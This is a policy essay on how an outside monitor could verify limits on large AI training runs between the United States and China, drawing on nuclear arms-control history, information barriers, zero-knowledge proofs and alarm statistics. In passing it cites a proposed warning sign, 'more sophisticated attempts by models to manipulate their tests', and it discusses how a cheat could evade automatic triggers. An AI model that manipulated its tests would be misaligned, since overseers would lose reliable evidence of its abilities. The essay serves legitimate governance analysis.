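*Dual Use Deception* (Vaynman and Volpe, 2023) rates 24 military technologies on two scales to find which ones make the condition hard to meet. Distinguishability is how easily an outsider can tell military from civilian uses, and integration is how widely armed forces and the economy use the technology. Inspectors need to look more closely at a technology when its military and civilian uses are hard to tell apart, and they will see more secrets if it is also highly integrated.

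Military nuclear technology is hard to distinguish from civilian, because a plant that enriches reactor fuel can also enrich uranium for a bomb. But nuclear technology has few other uses, so an inspector at the plant learns little about the rest of the country's armed forces. Warships are easy to tell from civilian ships, but inspecting one reveals more about the rest of the armed forces. Vaynman and Volpe call the worst combination the "dead zone", where a technology is both hard to distinguish and highly integrated, meaning that it has many other uses. They place five technologies there, including drones, cyber weapons and space technology after 1970, and find only one agreement covering any of them, the unverified Biological Weapons Convention.

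For example, during the talks on anti-satellite weapons in the late 1970s, Soviet negotiators repeatedly asked to include the American Space Shuttle in the ban, because a spacecraft that can dock with a satellite to repair it can also sabotage it. The Americans insisted that the Shuttle would never be a weapon but struggled to find a way to let the Soviets verify this. By 1984 the Reagan administration was telling Congress that inspections close enough to settle such questions could create an unacceptable risk.

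Vaynman and Volpe expect AI to fall into the dead zone too, and call the obstacles to controlling it insurmountable. Their forecast is mainly about military AI systems, whose purpose may be visible only in their code. The example agreement instead requires a monitor to tell whether a very large training run has taken place. That is easier than telling a military model from a civilian one, though training hidden inside declared inference remains difficult to detect. Lamberth and Scharre (2023), in *Arms Control for Artificial Intelligence*, similarly include restrictions on computing hardware among the ways states might verify limits on military AI.

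Integration is still a problem because, as Daley notes, one cluster may serve commercial products, permitted research, intelligence analysis and military programmes. AI data centres therefore rank somewhere in the middle for distinguishability and near the worst for integration. States have reached agreements on widely used equipment such as combat aircraft and armoured vehicles, but restricted where and when inspectors could go.

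The nuclear deal with Iran set another kind of boundary. According to Coe and Vaynman, it provided for close monitoring of reactors and centrifuge plants but none at the military bases where Iran had reportedly tested explosives. The example agreement could use size as the boundary. A classified site with 20,000 chips and no link to other sites could perform about 6.9 × 10^25 operations in 100 days, or 7 percent of the threshold. In a year it could reach only a quarter of the threshold. A monitor could count the chips and check the cables without asking what the site was computing. The size limit would stop working if the governments lowered the threshold to 1.2 × 10^25 operations, as they might have to after four years.

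### What a monitor could learn

Baker and colleagues are most concerned with protecting models, data and code. With a stolen copy of a model's weights, a rival could run the model without paying to train it. Stolen training code and data would help the rival build the next model. Daley adds that a monitor who saw none of these might still learn, for example, how quickly a country can mobilise its computing power and where the bottlenecks are.

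| Evidence | What it helps to check | What else it could reveal |
|---|---|---|
| Chip register | How much training is possible | Reserve capacity and the location of military users |
| Power readings | Whether the chips are busy | The pace of experiments and how often equipment fails |
| Fingerprints of data traffic | Whether the operator has altered its records | When the site is busiest |
| Saved states from training | Whether a run matches its declaration | Model weights and training methods |
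| Customers' questions and the answers | Whether the chips did the declared inference | Private data and intelligence work |
| Visits and interviews | Whether anyone has hidden equipment or work | Security weaknesses and staff whom spies might recruit |

Some disclosure is the purpose of the agreement. No technology could hide the details in an advance declaration and still give the warning.

Secrets also vary in size. Information is measured in bits, and one bit can record a yes or a no. A model of a trillion numbers, stored at 16 bits each, contains 1.6 × 10^13 bits. The day of the year a company plans to start its next training run takes fewer than nine bits. A monitor that released 300 bits a year would need more than 50 billion years to leak the model, but it could leak 33 such dates in the first year.

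### A machine that shows only a green or red light

An information barrier is equipment that measures something secret and shows inspectors only whether it passes a test. Nuclear scientists developed the idea for warheads. Suppose inspectors want to confirm that a sealed container holds weapons-grade plutonium. Plutonium gives off gamma rays at characteristic energies, and a full chart of them could reveal details of the weapon. The detector sends the chart to a computer that the inspectors cannot read. The computer calculates the ratio of two forms of plutonium, compares it with an agreed limit, turns on a green or red light and erases the chart. The equipment for the Trilateral Initiative followed this principle.

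The host will worry that the box secretly keeps the chart, and the inspectors will worry that it turns green whatever is in the container. Reading the design together is not enough, because the box may not match the drawings. The host could supply ten identical boxes. The inspectors would pick one at random to use and take several others home to dismantle. If the host has rigged all ten, the inspectors have a good chance of finding out. If it has rigged only one, they have a nine in ten chance of using one that hasn't been rigged. The box that measured the warhead stays behind, in case it still contains the secret.

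The INF Treaty depended on a similar idea. In the first round of talks, from 1980 to 1983, the United States proposed inspections "anytime anywhere", but American officials eventually decided they could not accept this, because Soviet inspectors would have had the same access to sensitive American plants. In the second round, the United States proposed a sensor at a single factory that would show whether a departing missile was of the banned type without revealing the technical details of the permitted ones. Coe and Vaynman think this change helped make the treaty possible. In terms of the condition, the change raised the maximum without lowering the minimum.

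The trusted cluster for recomputation would act as an information barrier for AI, releasing only what both sides agreed to disclose. In Cankaya's design, guards watch the cluster and the parties wipe its memory so that nothing else leaks. But a cluster that can run a large model is far more complicated than a box that compares two gamma-ray peaks, so it would be much harder for both sides to examine.

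A barrier also works only if a machine can do the check. *AI Researchers Must Help Lead Arms Control to Mitigate Military AI Risks* (2026) points out that nuclear verification relies on physical measurements that experts can check against objective standards. No comparable method can detect in advance the harm an AI system might do. A barrier could therefore report whether a declared run used more than 10^27 operations, but to report whether a model was safe, it would need a test that the two governments might not accept.

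Repeated questions can defeat a barrier. Inspectors who may ask whether a cluster has more than 500,000 chips, then more than 250,000, and so on, can find any number up to a million with 20 yes-or-no answers. *Agentic Witnessing* (2026) addresses this by limiting questions in a system where an AI model inside secure hardware inspects private code and may answer only "true", "false", "unsure" or "error". The limit keeps the leak to about 80 bits a session, equivalent to 40 answers of at most two bits each, or ten letters of ordinary text. That would reveal a negligible amount about model weights but would be more than enough to reveal dates and chip counts, especially over many sessions.

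An AI inspector could answer questions that are too vague for a simple instrument. Scher and Thiergart think this would be very useful if both sides could trust the AI. In one version of *Agentic Witnessing*, though, some of the private data goes to the company that hosts the AI model. A Chinese laboratory would be unlikely to send its code to an American company, or an American laboratory to a Chinese one.

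### Proving something without showing it

Zero-knowledge proofs, which might eventually replace the trusted cluster, reveal nothing except that a statement is true. For example, a colour-blind inspector might suspect that two balls are identical when one is red and the other green. The inspector hides the balls, swaps them or doesn't, then shows them again and asks whether they have changed places. A person who can see the colours will always know. A bluffer would be right half the time, and would get 20 answers in a row right only about once in a million attempts. After 20 correct answers, the inspector can be confident that the balls differ but still doesn't know which one is red.

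For AI, the operator first commits to a model by publishing a fingerprint that ties the operator to that model without revealing it. According to *Infrastructure for Verifiable AI* (2026), existing systems can then prove that the committed model produced a particular answer, that each step of training used the committed data and weights, or that the training had a required property. A proof of each step would suit the example agreement best, because a monitor could add up the operations without seeing the model.

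Such a proof takes far too much computation for a large model. *zkLLMPoT* (Liang, Guo and colleagues, 2026) instead describes a proof about the finished model. The company commits to the model, an auditor chooses test passages, and the company proves how the model performs on them. In the paper's benchmarks, producing a proof took 41 to 59 seconds for models with 1.1 to 1.5 billion parameters and 131 seconds for one with 13 billion. Those times are for passages of 512 word fragments and exclude some of the model's operations. Checking a proof took less than half a second.

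A model with 13 billion parameters performs about two operations per parameter for each word fragment it reads, or about 1.3 × 10^13 operations for 512 fragments. An H200 working at the rate assumed earlier would do this in 0.03 seconds. The proof therefore takes about 4,000 times as long as the calculation, although the two times are for different machines. If the same ratio applied to training, the 290,000 chips that could finish a run at the threshold in 100 days would need about 1,100 years to produce the proof.

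Random sampling would greatly reduce the computing needed. If the operator had to prove 300 randomly chosen slices, each a ten-millionth of the run, the proofs would need about 12 percent as much computing as the run itself, at the same ratio. If they all succeeded, the monitor could be 95 percent confident that no more than 1 percent of the run was false. Nobody has shown that the method works on models of that size, but that amount of computing would at least be conceivable. Another way to save computing is to accept a weaker guarantee. *Towards Verifiable AI with Lightweight Cryptographic Proofs of Inference* (2026) allows answers that are only approximately correct, which would let a cheat make some small changes.

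The secrecy guarantee also has conditions. *Certified in Theory, Broken in Practice* (2026), a paper on using these proofs to audit AI models, defines it for an exchange between an honest prover and an honest verifier. A monitor with a foreign spy on its staff might not follow the procedure honestly, so the two governments would need a stronger kind of proof that protects secrets even if the monitor cheats.

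A proof also covers only what the operator puts into it. *Can AI Oversight Be Zero Knowledge?* (2026) examines cases where checking an AI system's work requires outside judgement or measurement, such as a laboratory test of a drug the system designed. The example agreement has the same problem, because no calculation can show that the declared chips are all the chips in the country. Somebody still has to count the chips and read the power meters, which gives away other information.

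### Where the secrets stay, and for how long

Confidential computing is a cheaper way to keep a test private. *Piloting the world's first double-blind AI evaluations* (Isaac, Messing and Lum, 2026) describes a Google DeepMind pilot of such tests. But in *On TEEs for Privacy-Preserving Monitoring in AI Governance*, Gloria Z (2026) thinks it is unclear whether the hardware's security assumptions are acceptable for AI governance.

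A joint facility would rely on guards and locked rooms instead. If the trusted cluster were in Switzerland, the operator's training records would have to cross a border, and both governments would have to trust everyone who handled them on the way. If it were at the operator's site, the records would never leave, but the monitor would need to guard its equipment there all the time. The operator's site looks better for protecting secrets. A neutral country could still host the monitor's offices and the workshop where it takes equipment apart.

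The inspected government would also want a log of everything that left the room. *Enforcing Accountable Disclosure in Confidential AI* (2026) suggests that keeping such a log need not slow the work much. In its tests with AI agents, which often contact outside services, adding declarations made tasks take 0.44 percent longer.

Deciding how long to keep the data is harder. Better software would help a monitor find cheating in old records, but it could also find secrets in them. The operator should therefore hold the only full copy and delete it after a fixed period, perhaps two years, unless a dispute is under way. Both sides would have to approve any new program before it ran on the old data. The monitor would keep fingerprints and verdicts, which are much less useful to a thief than the full records.

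By contrast, the treaty that Scher and colleagues propose would require its technical body to give the United States and China all the information it received or generated, without filtering it. This would make it hard for the body to hide a violation, but Washington would also receive everything an inspector learned in a Chinese data centre. The Sinai mission's practice of sending both sides the same alert is a better model, provided that the alert contains only the finding and the evidence needed to support it.

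### Harmless data and better analysis

Minimal disclosure means releasing only what is needed to show compliance. One way to measure a leak is to count the possibilities that a rival can rule out. If a cluster might have been working on any of eight equally likely projects, and the monitor's report leaves only two, the report has leaked two bits. Daley cites recent work that measured leakage in six narrowly defined verification tasks and showed how to reduce it, but warns that success in these tasks does not show that a whole agreement could withstand a hostile government.

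Daley's main objection is that data which look harmless today may not stay harmless. A series of chip-use totals could show how often a laboratory runs experiments. Combined with satellite pictures, job advertisements and scientific papers, it might show when the next model is due. Adding random errors to hide the true figures can fail too. If a monitor added a random error of 20 percent to each weekly total, and the true figure stayed the same, the average of 100 reports would be accurate to about 2 percent. *When Honesty is Not Enough in AI Debate* (2026) describes a similar problem in AI debate, an oversight method in which AI systems argue about an answer. Accurate transcripts can reveal a lot over time, and even an exchange that is broken off reveals some information.

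Better monitoring could make an agreement harder to reach. A government that fears better analysis will release less data. Its rival will then be less sure that it is complying and will ask for more access, which will make the first government worry more about spying. Daley expects AI to speed up this cycle.

Harack (2026), in *AI Verification*, is more optimistic that new tools could make AI governance credible without requiring states or companies to expose their secrets. This optimism is reasonable because no analysis can extract more information from a message than it contains. If a barrier releases one bit and destroys its measurements, a better AI system ten years later will still have only that bit to work with. Daley's objection is therefore a strong argument for releasing very little, but a weaker one against monitoring itself.

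AI secrets may also lose their value faster than warhead designs. If training efficiency triples every year, a current method is 27 times as efficient as one from three years ago. But military workloads could reveal targets or sources that stay sensitive for decades, so it makes sense to keep the monitor away from them wherever counting chips is enough.

Harack's optimism seems justified for model weights and training methods, provided that engineers can build a barrier both sides trust. It is less convincing for the pace of experiments and reserve capacity, because the monitor needs chip counts and power readings and cannot reduce all of them to a yes-or-no answer. But those leaks are probably easier to tolerate. Satellites and sales records already reveal part of this information, the declarations reveal more, and a rival leaving the deal would gain less from it than from weights or training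 methods.

### The monitor as a target for spies

Coe and Vaynman suggest that a third party could in principle remove the trade-off. It would have all the access it needed and tell the other government only whether the host was complying. In practice, both governments would have to trust it to report compliance truthfully and keep everything else secret.

UNSCOM, the UN inspectorate in Iraq, failed at the second of these. The CIA penetrated its inspection teams and reportedly used their visits to coordinate with coup plotters. An inspectorate for the example agreement would be an even more attractive target, because its staff would visit the leading AI laboratories of both countries. Other governments would also want to recruit them, and companies might too.

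Background checks would not be enough to protect secrets. If each of 48 inspectors had an independent 1 percent chance of working for a foreign intelligence service, the chance that at least one did would be 38 percent. With 400 inspectors, it would be 98 percent. The two governments should therefore assume that the monitor has a spy on its staff and limit what each inspector can learn. Inspectors could work in pairs, carry no equipment of their own and rotate between sites. Information barriers would help most, because they show inspectors only whether a check was passed, which leaves them little to pass on.

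A third party helps protect secrets, but less than the theory suggests. It keeps a rival's officials out of the building and can do work that information barriers can't, such as walking through a site to look for undeclared equipment. But a corrupt inspector could still remember the layout and the engineers' names. Without information barriers, the main effect of using a third party would be that the rival government's spies worked for it secretly instead of openly.

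Governments have sometimes accepted that risk. In 1967 West German officials worried that the Soviet Union would use IAEA inspectors to steal the secrets of their civilian nuclear industry, according to Vaynman and Volpe. But they also recognised that inspections would show Moscow that West Germany was not secretly building a bomb, which gave Moscow less reason to attack. West Germany joined the Non-Proliferation Treaty and admitted the inspectors.

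## What happens when the evidence is unclear or a party cheats?

A monitor that sees only rough power readings and pass-or-fail results will occasionally suspect a government that is complying or miss one that is cheating. Before relying on the monitor, the two governments would have to decide how much doubt they could accept and how to respond when the evidence only partly supports an alleged breach.

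### Three inspections or seven

Talks on a nuclear test ban in the early 1960s stalled over how much doubt to accept. The United States wanted inspectors to visit the sites of some tremors that could have been tests or earthquakes. TIME's *World Test Ban Chronology* records that in August 1960 the United States suggested 20 visits a year and the Soviet Union offered three. In late 1961 the Soviet government withdrew its offer, saying the West only wanted to send in spies.

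The Soviet leader, Nikita Khrushchev, accepted inspections again in December 1962, in a letter that may have rested on a misunderstanding. The American negotiator Arthur Dean had twice spoken informally with a Soviet deputy foreign minister, without an interpreter. The Soviets concluded that the United States would settle for two to four inspections a year. Dean remembered suggesting eight to ten, according to the Office of the Historian's *Summary of Print Volume VII*, an official American account.

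By February 1963 Washington had cut its demand to seven inspections a year. In April President John F. Kennedy and British Prime Minister Harold Macmillan wrote to Khrushchev that the gap between three and seven "should not be impossible to resolve". Their letter, in the U.S. Department of State's *Telegram From the Department of State to the Embassy in the Soviet Union* (1963), suggested a quota covering several years. A newspaper report from that month, *Proposal To Khrushchev On Nuclear Test Ban*, put the offer at 30 inspections over seven years, or just over four a year. In July Khrushchev refused any inspections, which ended hopes of a complete ban that year.

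A hypothetical example shows why seismologists could not settle the argument. Suppose that instruments left 50 unexplained tremors a year, that five of them were secret tests, and that inspectors chose sites at random. Three visits would have a 28 percent chance of finding at least one test, and seven would have a 55 percent chance. A government would still have to judge whether 55 percent was enough.

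American officials also disagreed about whether to ban all nuclear tests. Goodby, who worked on the talks, recalls in *The US Arms Control and Disarmament Agency in 1961–63* that the defence secretary supported a complete ban, believing that the United States was ahead in the technology. The CIA doubted that anyone could verify such a ban. The Joint Chiefs of Staff said in April 1963 that they wanted any treaty to permit tests too small to detect.

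According to Daley's summary, Nancy Gallagher's history of these disputes treats the choice as a political judgement within limits set by the technical evidence. Gallagher's earlier dissertation, *The politics of verification and the control of nuclear tests, 1945-1980*, adds that people use arguments about verification to promote the security outcome they want. That seems true of at least some of the American agencies. Their doubts may still have been sincere and correct, since a small explosion in a large cavern might have escaped the seismographs.

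For AI, Daley proposes joint tests in which both sides agree beforehand on what kind of cheating to simulate, disclose who is funding the tests, and report the uncertainty in the results. A critic who called the example agreement unverifiable would then have to point to a form of evasion that had worked in a test. This would make it harder to reopen the same technical argument whenever a deal looked close, though political disputes would remain.

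The best-known American definition of "enough" verification comes from Paul Nitze, who negotiated the INF Treaty. According to Ford (2009), in *FMCT Verification*, Nitze wanted to be able to detect any militarily significant violation "in time to respond effectively" and so deny the violator the benefit. Secretary of State James Baker later added that verification should also reveal patterns of small violations. Ford points out that what counts as significant depends on what the parties already have. Material for 30 extra warheads would not transform the position of a country that had 200 or 300, but material for one or two could matter a lot to a country that had none. Similarly, one undeclared training run might matter little between two countries that each declared a dozen a year, unless that run put one of them ahead.

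### What an alarm is worth

Suppose there is a 5 percent chance that a given data centre is hiding a training run. The monitor's test raises an alarm at 90 percent of sites that are hiding a run and at 5 percent of sites that are not. Out of 2,000 such sites, 100 would be hiding a run, and 90 of those would set off the alarm. So would 95 of the other 1,900. An alarm would therefore be correct in 90 cases out of 185, or about 49 percent of the time. The test is fairly accurate, but false alarms outnumber real ones because so few sites are hiding a run.

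A second source of evidence makes a large difference. Suppose the monitor checks each alarm with a different method that has the same error rates, such as recomputation after an odd power reading. The second method would confirm 81 of the 90 real cases and only about five of the 95 false ones, so a second alarm would raise the chance that the party had cheated to about 94 percent. If the second method found nothing, the chance would fall to 9 percent.

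Combining two methods works only if they make their mistakes independently. An unusual but legitimate program might confuse both. If the second method repeated half of the first one's false alarms, there would be cheating only 63 percent of the time when both raised an alarm. A power meter is therefore better paired with an employee who reports a hidden project than with a satellite's estimate of heat, because the meter and the satellite both measure electricity use.

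The result also depends on how suspicious somebody was to begin with:

| Suspicion beforehand | After one alarm | After a second, independent alarm | If the second check finds nothing |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1% | 15% | 77% | 2% |
| 5% | 49% | 94% | 9% |
| 20% | 82% | 99% | 32% |

After a single alarm, an official who had put the chance of cheating at 1 percent would still think a mistake more likely, while one who had put it at 20 percent would think cheating more likely. Both would have calculated correctly. SIPRI's *Technology and politics*, a study from the 1980s, observes that judgements of non-compliance "cannot be abstracted from the political and psychological atmosphere" around them. The table shows one reason for this, and also that more evidence can bring the two officials closer together.

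False alarms would be routine. At the 480 visits a year in the earlier staffing estimate, a 5 percent error rate would produce about 24 even if nobody cheated. If each one became a diplomatic incident, the agreement probably wouldn't last long.

### From a query to a finding

Most alarms should therefore be settled as technical questions. Suppose an operator has declared that a site does only inference, but the site's power use stays unusually steady for ten days, as it might during training. The secretariat sends the readings to both governments and asks the operator to explain them. The operator replies that it has been processing a huge batch of documents for one customer. The secretariat reruns a sample of that work on the trusted cluster, and if the results and the chip time match, it closes the case. Otherwise, inspectors visit the site, check how the chips are connected and interview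 the technicians. The secretariat reports what they found, and the two governments decide whether it is a breach.

If the operator had two days to reply, and the recomputation, visit and report took another 13, the governments would have their answer 25 days after the suspicious activity began. A training run at the threshold would then have 71 days left on 300,000 chips, or four days left on a million.

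Past disputes moved much more slowly. In 1983 American satellites spotted a large radar under construction near Krasnoyarsk, in Siberia. The ABM Treaty allowed new early-warning radars only on the edge of a country and facing outwards, so that they would be less useful for guiding a defence of the interior. This one was far inland and faced across Soviet territory. The United States raised it in the treaty's joint body, the Standing Consultative Commission, and the Soviet side answered that the radar was for tracking objects in space, which the treaty permitted. Both sides agreed that the radar existed but disagreed about its purpose, as the United States and China might with a data centre, and the commission had no power to settle the question.

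The argument lasted until 1989, when the Soviet foreign minister, Eduard Shevardnadze, admitted that the radar broke the treaty and his government agreed to dismantle it. By then the United States had said it would not conclude a new strategic arms treaty while the violation continued. The Soviet Union also had a new leader who wanted better relations, and it is hard to know which mattered more. The six-year delay did fairly little harm because the radar never went into operation.

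Sometimes the rule itself is unclear. The SALT II agreement of 1979 let each side encrypt the data its missiles transmitted during test flights, except where this would impede verification. As SIPRI explains, the agreement did not clearly define which encryption impeded verification, and in 1984 President Ronald Reagan accused the Soviet Union of breaking this rule. The example agreement would have the same problem if it required operators to let the monitor read "relevant" traffic between chips. It should list the links that operators may encrypt and specify who holds the keys.

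The United States and Russia never agreed on the facts about Russia's 9M729 missile. The United States publicly accused Russia of breaking the INF Treaty in 2014, and the treaty's commission met in 2016 and 2017 without resolving the dispute. In January 2019 Russia showed journalists and foreign officers what it said was the missile's canister, but the Americans stayed away, arguing that a static display could not show how far the missile flew. Russia also accused the United States of breaking the treaty with missile defence launchers in Europe. The United States gave notice of withdrawal in February 2019, and the treaty ended that August. Russia kept the 9M729, and before the end of August the United States tested a ground-launched missile that the treaty would have banned.

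### After detection, what?

In *The Violation of Arms-Control Agreements* (1960), the strategist Fred Iklé argued that the risk of detection will not deter a government unless it also expects the consequences to outweigh its gains. He published a longer version the next year, which Roberts (2001) discusses in *Revisiting Fred Iklé's 1961 Question, "After Detection—What?"*. Iklé distinguished two military responses. A restorative response returns the injured side to the position it would have been in without the agreement, for example by resuming the weapons programme it had stopped. A punitive response leaves the cheat worse off than it would have been without the agreement. Iklé thought restoration was a weak deterrent, because the cheat gains if nobody notices and otherwise breaks even. The American response in the INF case was mostly restorative.

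On 30 August 1961 the Soviet Union announced that it was resuming nuclear tests, ending a moratorium it had observed with the United States and Britain since 1958. Within a week Kennedy ordered underground tests to resume, but the United States did not begin testing in the atmosphere until 25 April 1962, according to the Office of the Historian. Kennedy's advisers disagreed for months about whether to resume atmospheric tests, and Macmillan did not think the United States had to respond in kind. Although Moscow had announced the breach, so no one had to detect it, the restorative response took nearly eight months. That is more than twice as long as a training run at the threshold on 300,000 chips.

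The simple model of trust from the first section assumed restoration, since a caught cheat just went back to racing. Catching a little over a third of breaches could be enough in that model, but only because mutual restraint was worth 3, against 1 for racing. If a government valued restraint at only 1.2, the monitor would have to catch more than 93 percent of breaches, even if the rival was certain to keep the agreement. A punishment that lowered the cheat's payoff by a further 2 would reduce that figure to 56 percent. *Deterrence of Arms Control Treaty Evasion by Suspect Site Inspections* (1989) similarly treats deterrence as depending on both the chance of detection and the value of evasion to the cheat. For a government that sees little value in the agreement, stronger penalties can partly make up for weaker monitoring.

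Penalties also hurt whoever imposes them. Iklé wrote that the injured side might hesitate to risk other policies that seemed "more promising and important than countering an accomplished evasion". The United States and China could easily hesitate for this reason, since their leaders spent much of 2026 protecting a tariff truce. A president who learned of an undeclared Chinese training run a week before signing a trade deal would have a strong reason to call the evidence inconclusive.

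The 2015 Iran nuclear deal tried to remove that option to do nothing. If a party formally complained of a serious breach, UN sanctions would return after 30 days unless the Security Council voted to keep them lifted. Any permanent member, including one that had complained, could veto that vote, so Russia and China could not protect Iran by blocking action. Britain, France and Germany started the process on 28 August 2025, and the sanctions returned a month later.

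The procedure worked as its designers intended, but it did not save the deal. The United States had left in 2018, Iran had been exceeding the limits since 2019, and Israel and the United States had bombed Iranian nuclear sites in June 2025. Iran, Russia and China all rejected the restored sanctions as invalid. The penalty was automatic only after a government triggered it, and three European governments waited years to do so.

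### Acting before the run ends

Inspectors could watch the destruction of a banned missile, and the Soviet Union could take down its radar, but nobody could verify that a trained model was gone. A government could delete it in front of inspectors and keep a copy on a few disks. If the cheating were discovered only after the model was trained, the finding would be what Daley calls "information, not a warning". It would be useful for the injured side to learn that its rival had cheated and might have a more powerful model, but it could not restore the earlier position.

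If training methods become three times as efficient each year, stopping a run after half its intended operations still leaves a model about as good as the full run would have produced seven and a half months earlier. An alarm in the first few weeks would therefore be much more useful than one in the second month.

Triggering inspections automatically would save time. Andersson Sundén and colleagues propose that unusual patterns of computing should trigger an inspection, so that no government has to accuse another. They note that states have been reluctant to request a challenge inspection of a country with a powerful friend, and under the example agreement both parties would be great powers. Under the Chemical Weapons Convention, a three-quarters majority of the executive council can also block a challenge inspection, according to NDU Press (2018). An automatic trigger would avoid that vote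 too.

Wan, Miars and colleagues (2026) also favour triggers in *Trust but Quantify*. They scored the verification in 31 arms control agreements from 0 to 100, and START I (59), New START (57), the INF Treaty (54) and the Iran deal (49) scored highest. They conclude that depth of access and automatic triggers matter most when cheating is likely, and that triggers would be easier to apply to AI than deep access. The scores are weak evidence that these two features matter most, because Wan and colleagues chose to give them extra weight. None of the four agreements is still in force, so strong verification did not protect them from political disputes.

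Automatic triggers can be gamed. A cheat who knew that ten steady days set off an alarm would interrupt the run on the ninth. The monitor would therefore also need random visits and a trigger for repeated near misses, which James Baker's addition to Nitze's standard was meant to catch. A government could also set off alarms with harmless activity until the inspectors stopped taking them seriously.

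If half of all alarms are false, a single alarm justifies a closer look but not a penalty. The agreement could let one alarm start an inspection automatically, but require a second, independent method to confirm cheating before any penalty applied. A hidden run might continue in the meantime. The treaty proposed by Scher and colleagues would make operators switch off any chips whose use the monitor could not verify, with inspectors checking that they stayed off. The host would then bear the losses when the evidence was unclear, which would give operators a reason to keep good records. But switching off 100,000 chips for five days would waste roughly $11 million of hardware time, assuming that each chip costs about $31,000 and lasts four years. Twenty-four such false alarms a year would cost around $260 million, not counting the disruption to customers.

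Temporarily limiting the data passed between groups of chips, as described earlier, would be less disruptive. The operator could keep serving customers while a hidden training run slowed drastically, and the monitor would lift the limit once it had an explanation. This seems the best immediate response at sites that are supposed to do only inference.

Daley suggests escalating penalties for confirmed breaches, such as more intensive inspection or suspended market access. Suspending chip sales is the obvious American penalty, but it would take effect slowly because China would keep the chips it already had. The threat also works only while there are sales to suspend, and each export control that Washington imposes for other reasons leaves it with less to withhold. China does not supply the United States with advanced AI chips, so it would need a different penalty, perhaps restricting exports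 of the rare-earth minerals that electronics manufacturers need, as it did in 2025. Either penalty would also hurt companies in the country imposing it.

*The U.S. and China will never trust each other on AI* (Wagman, 2026) proposes that the two countries agree on a response before any violation occurs. Wagman, a former head of Israel's anti-money-laundering authority, suggests a shared list of warning signs, including rapid growth in the research that AI systems do unaided, more sophisticated attempts by models to manipulate their tests, and unusual jumps in computing. If the signs showed dangerous abilities arriving faster than safeguards, specified kinds of development would slow or pause. Wagman accepts that perfect verification is impossible, and aims to make cheating detectable and its consequences serious enough that compliance is the rational choice.

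The brake is attractive because a government could apply it without admitting or alleging a breach. But the monitor in the example agreement would see only one of these signs, the jump in computing. The others would appear first inside a company, which could delay reporting them, and somebody would have to judge whether the safeguards were keeping up. A brake also caps development while it lasts, and any cap increases the temptation to cheat. Wagman's plan would work best as an addition to the example agreement, starting with signs that a meter can record. For instance, both governments could agree to a joint review whenever the number of chips connected for a single training run doubled within three months.

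### Who would punish a breach

Since the monitor could not coerce either country, it would depend on states to punish a breach. Roberts notes that several weapons treaties make the UN Security Council the last resort for serious breaches. But the United States and China can each veto any action against themselves. Other countries might also not want to act. Roberts observes that Middle Eastern members of the Non-Proliferation Treaty showed little interest in restoring North Korea's compliance, and that East Asian members showed little interest in restoring Iraq's. Most governments would probably show as little interest in an undeclared training run in Nevada or Inner Mongolia.

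The monitor would be most useful for making the evidence believable. In the "Yellow Rain" allegations of the early 1980s, the Reagan administration accused the Soviet Union and its allies of using chemical and biological weapons in Afghanistan and Southeast Asia. It failed to persuade many friendly governments, some of which concluded that they could not trust America to get its evidence right. Roberts adds that governments may find it more convenient to dispute the evidence than to impose penalties. A joint secretariat's report based on two independent methods would at least make that excuse harder to use.

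The two governments could give the monitor more power. Scher and colleagues would let their treaty's governing council disable chips remotely when it could not verify compliance. The United States and China would both sit on that council, so either might be able to block the order. If the monitor could act alone, an outside body could shut down data centres that run a country's businesses and perhaps its armed forces. Khrushchev objected to much milder controls in 1961, saying they would subject Soviet defence "to the will of a third party", and demanded a three-man board instead of a single administrator.

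A safer arrangement would make penalties the default, as the Iranian deal did. Once the secretariat had confirmed a breach by two methods, the injured government's penalties would begin after a fixed period, perhaps ten days, unless that government waived them. It would enforce them through its own export licences and customs officers. A president could still sign the waiver to protect a trade deal, but only after both governments had received the monitor's report.

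## Would Washington and Beijing accept an outside monitor?

Neither government has proposed an outside monitor for AI, and Trump opposes most of the rules that a monitor might check. On 19 November 2026, before meeting Xi that day, he told Asia-Pacific leaders in Shenzhen that AI was "almost completely good" but had "some bad elements" that needed careful management. He added that the United States opposed "any form of robust regulation" and would not allow it, according to Business Standard's *Trump warns against robust regulations that would 'stifle' AI industry* (2026). A deal that made American companies declare their largest training runs and admit inspectors would presumably count as robust regulation.

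### What officials have said

In September, Trump claimed that leaving AI alone was "China's position also", as Political Wire reported. But at the White House the same day, Xi spoke of a responsibility to manage AI for good and keep it under human control. The Business Times' *‘Under human control’* (2026) took this as a sign of some openness to boundaries, and Euronews' *Trump rejects global AI regulation as Xi calls for safety cooperation* (2026) found the same contrast between them in Shenzhen.

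Bessent has come closer than Trump to endorsing some kind of monitoring. Lonergan (2026) reports in *Can Washington and China Build Confidence Around AI and Stability?* that when US officials proposed the incident channel, Bessent said it was very important to move towards "more transparency" between the two leading AI powers. But Lonergan classes the September steps as confidence-building measures, voluntary acts meant to prevent accidents and misunderstandings, rather than arms control.

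In China, the Foreign Ministry's arms control department handles AI alongside nuclear weapons and missiles, while in Washington several agencies handle it. AsiaOne's *US, China security experts propose nuclear-style safeguards for AI risks* (2026) also reports Beijing's view that AI safety should not become a pretext for technological barriers, probably a reference mainly to US export controls. The Chinese officials it quotes want humans to control weapons, but none offers to admit inspectors.

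China admits outside inspectors for other purposes. The IAEA inspects some of its civilian nuclear plants alongside Chinese agencies, and the OPCW inspects its chemical industry. China belongs to both organisations, so it would probably find monitoring by a third party easier to accept than monitoring by American officials. The nuclear precedent is fairly weak, though, because China is a recognised nuclear power and could choose which plants to offer for inspection.

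### The case against signing anything

In Washington, several analysts support talks with China but oppose a binding deal. R Street Institute's *AI Dialogue with China* uses two treaties to show how the side that keeps its word can lose. The Washington Naval Treaty of 1922 limited the battleships of five powers. Japan left the system in 1934 and began building freely, after the other four had spent years planning their navies around the limits. The Soviet Union stayed in the Biological Weapons Convention but cheated. R Street adds that AI has no equivalent of a ship's tonnage for inspectors to measure.

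The naval treaty is a reasonable warning about caps, and compute is a rough equivalent of tonnage, since both measure the size of a project better than its power. But the warning applies much less to the example agreement, which lets both countries train models as large as they like, so if one left, the other would be no weaker for having complied. The Biological Weapons Convention had no inspections, so its failure is at least as good an argument for verification as against agreements.

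Dodge and Hochberg (2026) argue in *Artificial Intelligence Arms Control Would Be a Disastrous Mistake* that American law would force American companies to obey a treaty, while the Chinese Communist Party could let its own companies ignore it. They add that China is behind in advanced models and chips, so it would gain from anything that slowed both countries. They think verification is close to impossible, because the same model can write a legal brief or a phishing campaign without any change that an inspector could see. They would rather deny China chips, chipmaking tools, cloud access and skilled people for as long as possible.

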